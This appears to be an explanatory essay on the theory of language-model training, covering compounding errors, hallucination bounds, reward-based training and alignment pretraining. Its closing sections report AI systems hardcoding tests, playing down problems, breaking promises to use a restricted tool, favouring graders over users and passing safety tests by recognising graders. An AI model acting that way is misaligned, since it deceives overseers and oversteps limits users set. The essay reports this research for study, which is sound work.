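When a model generates a long text, it predicts each token partly from its own earlier output, which can include mistakes unlike anything in its training data. Rohatgi and colleagues cite several researchers, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, who suggest that this is a fundamental limitation. In a simple version of the argument, each token has a 0.1% chance of being an unrecoverable mistake. Only 37% of 1,000-token answers would then avoid such a mistake, and practically no 10,000-token answers would.

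This calculation assumes that the error rate does not change with text length. When the set of candidates contains the truth, the Hellinger bound already applies to complete texts that the model generates from its own output. Longer training texts supply more tokens, and if the model uses the same parameters at every position, its error per token can fall enough to offset the extra length.

Under misspecification, errors can compound as sequences get longer. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best candidate's squared distance from the data is ε², but the squared distance for the candidate that maximum likelihood selects grows like ε² times the number of tokens, until it approaches the largest possible value.

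As a simplified example, suppose 1% of documents are in Welsh and the rest in English. Model A writes perfect English but gives each Welsh token a tenth of its correct probability. Model B handles both languages but makes small, independent errors that raise its loss by 0.01 nats per token.

| Tokens per text | KL divergence, A | KL divergence, B | Squared distance, A | Squared distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
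| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.84 |

Maximum likelihood favors B at every length because A's loss on the Welsh texts is so large. But A's output is nearly always faultless, whereas B makes small errors that add up until its long texts are easy to tell from real ones. Which model is better depends on whether users need Welsh.

Changing the loss offers limited help. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for every method that adds up a separate loss for each token, there are cases in which the error factor grows at least in proportion to length. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because, in their construction, the best candidate's squared distance halves with each added token. At 100 tokens it is about 10⁻³⁰, so even a hundredfold increase would be harmless. The construction also gives each position its own parameters, whereas a transformer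 uses the same parameters at every position. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and leave a stronger construction as an open question.

They also show that the data contain enough information to avoid compounding. An existing method, the ρ-estimator, keeps the error factor constant by comparing pairs of candidates on whole texts and limiting how much any one text can count, but it is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for a simple class of linear models.

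### Measuring the drift

Real language models become less certain of the next token as they generate longer text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, the average log loss on text it generated itself. The two would be equal if the model matched the data. They tested base models, which have only been pretrained, from four families with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution and generated up to 1,024 more. Over successive tokens, loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text rose. Earlier studies had linked such a rise to more errors in the text.

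Larger models had little advantage in prose. The gap between entropy and loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a tenfold larger model had a gap only about 11% smaller. For code the power was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halved the gap. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model starts to err after producing something that appeared only once in its training data, and that prose contains more of these rare items than code. A simple calculation based on this idea roughly predicted how fast the gap shrank with size, though they tested only three data sets. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster with size than the older ones.

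Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy, as does sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens. This helps to explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers even though base models drift. Both methods also raised the loss on human text, a sign of reduced diversity. Cao and colleagues prove that an algorithm could remove the drift without raising the loss if it could predict how much entropy each possible next token would lead to. Their version is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

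### What a limited tester can detect

Cao and Vempala obtain a more encouraging result by judging the model on fewer tokens at a time. Their tester reads the beginning of a real document, followed by k tokens from either the model or the document, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones. For example, a tester that outputs 1 when it finds faulty arithmetic has an advantage of 0.3 if it finds such errors in 30% of the model's continuations and in none of the real ones.

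They prove that minimizing next-token loss, at a suitable network size, yields a model against which no tester up to a given size has an advantage greater than ε. The required network size grows only polynomially with k, the tester's size and 1/ε, and does not depend on document length.

The proof uses boosting, which turns any successful tester into a better model. In the arithmetic example, we multiply the probability of each faulty continuation by e^(−0.3), about 0.74, and rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. For a tester with advantage α, this kind of correction lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token, which is 0.00225 here if k = 10. A slightly larger network can contain the tester and apply the correction. So if the best slightly larger network can't lower the loss by ε²/(4k), we know that no tester of the given size has an advantage above ε, without having to identify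 the testers.

The number of such reductions is limited because the loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, at most about 41,000 reductions are possible. Choosing a network size at random from a list of ten times that many sizes therefore works at least 90% of the time.

The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a working memory, but not transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible expected loss, and leaves open how much data this takes. The tester always starts from human text and reads only k tokens, so the theorem does not rule out drift over longer stretches.

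The network may also take exponentially long to run. This is probably unavoidable for sentences that list the prime factors of large numbers, because a small tester can check the factors by multiplying them, but the network has to find them.

### Why a good fit produces false statements

A small program can check arithmetic or grammar, but checking people's birthdays requires a list of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will get such facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors. These plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

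Their proof uses the language model as a classifier of valid and false texts. If there are |E| plausible false texts, the classifier accepts any text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Its test set is half valid texts from the data distribution and half false texts picked at random. With |V| for the number of valid texts, the result is

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate of classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

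Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model and the data in the total probability of texts above the threshold.

Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the false texts and rejects 30% of the valid ones, so its error rate is 20%. Each false text it accepts has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates these texts at least 10% of the time. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its probability below the threshold, as the data do. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that 30%, which is small if false texts far outnumber valid ones. The rest goes to false texts. Adding the 10% from above the threshold, the model's error rate is at least 40% minus |V|/|E|.

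Training on cross-entropy pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too little probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would reduce the loss, so a model that minimizes the loss must be calibrated in this sense. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated and has a high loss.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the birthday of someone missing from its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such people will come up, using the share of training examples that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, about 20% of new ones will concern people the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The unavoidable errors concern these unseen people, not the people seen once, whose birthdays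 the model may well have memorized.

The 20% figure leaves out correction terms. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, their theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum is less than 8%. *Innovation* (2026) points out a related weakness in a bound that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. One form of that bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough, and removing the dependence on corpus size requires a further assumption about the probabilities of facts.

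### Why the errors survive later training

Calibration makes these errors unavoidable only for base models. Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who select models by these scores favour models that guess.

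Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so it seemed to make the models worse. With the scoring rule stated, it improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

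This experiment shows that scoring rules affect which methods look good, but not how many of today's hallucinations they cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real works with unanswerable ones, because the model has about equally little information in both cases but the honest answer differs.

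*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides more direct evidence about incentives. It describes further training of Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, using a reward that gave an admission of uncertainty the same credit as a correct answer. Afterwards the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in another, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, which would still lower its score on an ordinary leaderboard.

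## Deciding whether imitating the data is enough

Even a model that matched its training data perfectly might lack abilities its developers need, or it might have those abilities and use them badly. These problems have different causes and remedies.

### Whether human text limits ability

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. He was replying to the common argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Examples include lists of the prime factors of large numbers and the results sections of scientific papers, where the writer only had to record what happened but a model has to work it out in advance. If the next word reports whether a drug worked or failed, a model that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 has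 a loss of 0.693 nats on that word. A model that can predict the drug's effects well enough to give the right outcome a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats. Getting better at such predictions keeps lowering the loss, even once the model can predict more than the writer could.

A model can predict text better than people do without writing better than they do. If it matched human text exactly, its writing would be as good as human writing and contain the same kinds of mistakes. A commenter under the essay pointed out that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and would lose easily to a program built to win. Another replied that if the game records name the winner before the moves, a user can ask for a game that White wins and get better play.

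Suppose White's players choose a strong move 30% of the time and win 80% of those games, and choose a weak move 70% of the time and win 40%. White played the strong move in 46% of the games it won. Asking the model for a win therefore raises the chance that it picks the strong move from 30% to 46%, but it still picks the weak move more than half the time.

The pseudonymous writer janus describes language models as simulators. In this view, the trained network is more like the laws of physics than like a person. It extends a text step by step, and any goals or skills belong to the characters in the text. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports another writer's suggestion that ChatGPT is a model simulating a character called the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". If so, the ability a user sees depends partly on which character the prompt and training have selected.

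Yudkowsky rejects both "imitator" and "simulator" as descriptions of language models. A commenter supported this with the example of documents that print a cryptographic hash followed by the text it was computed from. A hash is a string of digits that is quick to compute from a text but infeasible to reverse. A simulator could choose a text, compute its hash, and print the hash before the text. Likelihood training discourages this, because the chosen hash would almost never match the one in the real document. A model that can't reverse the hash does best by treating each hexadecimal digit as uniformly random, which gives a loss of ln 16, or about 2.77 nats, per digit. When sampled, it prints a meaningless hash and then an unrelated text.

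The researcher Jan Kulveit replied under Yudkowsky's essay the next day. He agreed that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human level, but disputed that the training task is harder than being a human. He argued that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would require about as much understanding as predicting the internet perfectly. Neither brains nor networks come close to perfect prediction, so the optimum of an objective is weak evidence of what a trained system will do. For a network with limited capacity, the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the process behind them, so the network may end up reasoning much as people do.

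Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related point using a version of rock paper scissors in which players see an encrypted version of their opponent's move before choosing their own. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky clarified that he wrote the essay only to answer the argument that imitating human text can't produce abilities humans lack. He agreed that solving the AI's task perfectly is not harder in principle than solving human tasks perfectly. Kulveit accepted the conclusion but still thought parts of the reasoning were invalid.

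The two therefore agree that the objective doesn't limit a model to human ability. This leaves open how capable a real network becomes, and how it gets there. Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

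We also learn little from the loss about how a network works inside. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The network represents quantities as positions along spirals in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the spirals, a method that the next-token loss does not specify.

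### What reward-based training changes

A later review comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what pure text prediction can achieve "academic in 2024", because developers were already using many other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader only has to recognize a good answer, so the model can learn from a proof or program that no person has written.

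The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that going beyond imitation is becoming necessary because models will soon have little more to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* adds that no human data exists above human level, so AI would have to generate such data itself, which reinforcement learning already makes possible.

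Maximum likelihood can still guide training when the model is no longer imitating data. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) considers tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, and treats "the answer is right" as the observed outcome. If the model solves a task with probability p, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p over tasks, while maximum likelihood maximizes the average of log p. The slope of log p is 1/p times the slope of p, so maximum likelihood gives a task a weight of 100 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. Raising the success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.693 to the log-likelihood, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.020, although the two improvements count equally in ordinary reinforcement learning.

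The two objectives are related by a series:

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. The first term is p − 1, which has the same slope as p, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood. The approximation gets worse as tasks get harder. At p = 0.01, the first term is −0.99, while ln p is −4.61. The later terms reward succeeding at least once in several attempts, which matters for best-of-N sampling.

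Developers usually can't compute log p directly, because a model can reach the right answer through too many chains of reasoning to add up, so they estimate its gradient from samples. Suppose the model makes N attempts at a task and K of them succeed. For each success, training computes the change in parameters that would make that attempt more probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up these changes and divides by N. The new method, MaxRL, divides by K instead, a one-line code change. With one success in 100 attempts, that success gets a weight of 1 instead of 0.01.

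Dividing by K gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the series cut off after N terms. More attempts therefore bring the objective itself closer to likelihood, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise. The version used in practice also subtracts an average to reduce noise, and its series stops after N − 1 terms. The table below compares the weights with those of GRPO, a popular method that divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

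| Success rate | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train on the exact likelihood. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy training, while ordinary reinforcement learning hardly improved from its low starting point. They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, RLOO, with 128 attempts, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

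In a test with limited data, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over a set of school math problems. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, and their success over many attempts fell sharply. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

The largest experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 attempts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, sampling was also 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as with GRPO.

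MaxRL currently handles only right-or-wrong rewards, and with a limited number of attempts it still underweights the hardest tasks, as the table shows. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives harder tasks more attempts without changing the total. In image classification with an average of 128 attempts, this raised the similarity between the sampled gradient and the exact likelihood gradient from 0.43 to 0.63, where 1 means the same direction. It also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success over 512 attempts on a mathematics competition by 6.67 percentage points.

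Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, questions whether likelihood is the right target. The paper considers weights of 1/p^γ, where p is the task's pass rate, γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 is likelihood. With limited training, the best γ depends on how developers will measure success, how easily training can improve each task, and how noisy the estimates are. The argument is theoretical, but likelihood also carries a practical risk because the 1/p weight magnifies a grader's mistakes. If only cheats pass a task, and they make up 1% of attempts, likelihood weights them 100 times as heavily as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

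### Typical text and good answers

Likelihood training teaches a model what is typical of its corpus, but users want answers that are true and helpful. Suppose 70% of the pages that discuss some medical question repeat a myth. A model that fits the corpus will repeat the myth about 70% of the time, and fitting the corpus better will only bring it closer to 70%. A calibrated base model also makes errors about facts missing from its data.

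OpenAI argued against plain imitation in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It said that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, which is still maximum likelihood but on different data. It then asked people to rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used those predictions as rewards in further training. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

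Changing the pretraining data can also change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, flagging about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text from the corpus. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

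The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

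| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model with no preference would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence, especially because it also appeared on the textbook questions. Adding good examples also worked better than removing AI discussion. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should act in such situations, whereas many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

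All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model that had seen bad behaviour ended up better than the ordinary one, so the harmful effect did not last as the beneficial one did. Post-training made the best model slightly worse in some settings, perhaps because its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by users.

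Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A choice between two written options mainly shows what the model expects an AI assistant to do. It doesn't show how the model would act over a long task with tools and real consequences. These models were too weak to attempt such a task. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning after pretraining, and could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. In a separate test, the added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in other areas too.

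### What a grader can teach by accident

Training with rewards can correct bad habits a model learned from the corpus, but it also creates new problems. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and playing down problems.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's broader tendency to base its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

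Their method trains two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles, textbooks and papers. In the first copy's set, graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's set reverses these preferences. If the first copy then writes many more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader over the user. Using only one set couldn't show this, because training on text about list comprehensions might make a model use them more, regardless of who prefers them.

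*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies its method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. The paper also describes a test in which a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds it needs the tool to finish the task.

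| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It is more informative than the individual rates because both sets of documents discussed honesty, which may have made the models keep more promises overall. The trend on coding tasks varied between tests, and the results don't show how the released o3 behaves after safety training.

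The method gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model can score well on safety tests because it recognizes what they reward. Penalizing such a model's bad behaviour may teach it only which situations have a grader.

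### Choosing what to change

A developer should look at the data first when a model's fault is also common in the corpus. If 30% of the programs in the corpus fail to check their inputs and about 30% of the model's programs do the same, a lower loss won't help. Removing bad programs or adding good ones might, and the developer can first try this with a short extra round of training on an existing base model. The developer should also start with the data if the model never solves a problem in hundreds of attempts, because reinforcement learning then has no successes to learn from.

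Post-training makes more sense when the model can do a task but rarely does. At a success rate of 1%, 16 attempts include at least one success 15% of the time, and 128 attempts do 72% of the time, so there are some successes to reward. If people can write good answers, fine-tuning on those answers is simpler. Rewards are more useful when people or programs can check an answer but can't easily write one.

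If training improves the metric it targets but worsens another that users depend on, the objective may be the problem. For example, reinforcement learning might make a model more likely to solve a task in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 100 attempts. Giving more weight to hard tasks, as MaxRL does, is worth trying if the product generates many programs and runs tests to pick one, but it may bring little benefit if the product generates only one answer.

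If the reward keeps rising while independent checks stay flat or get worse, the developer should fix the grader before looking for better ways to maximize its score. Those checks should include cases where the model has evidence that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting for the finished model.
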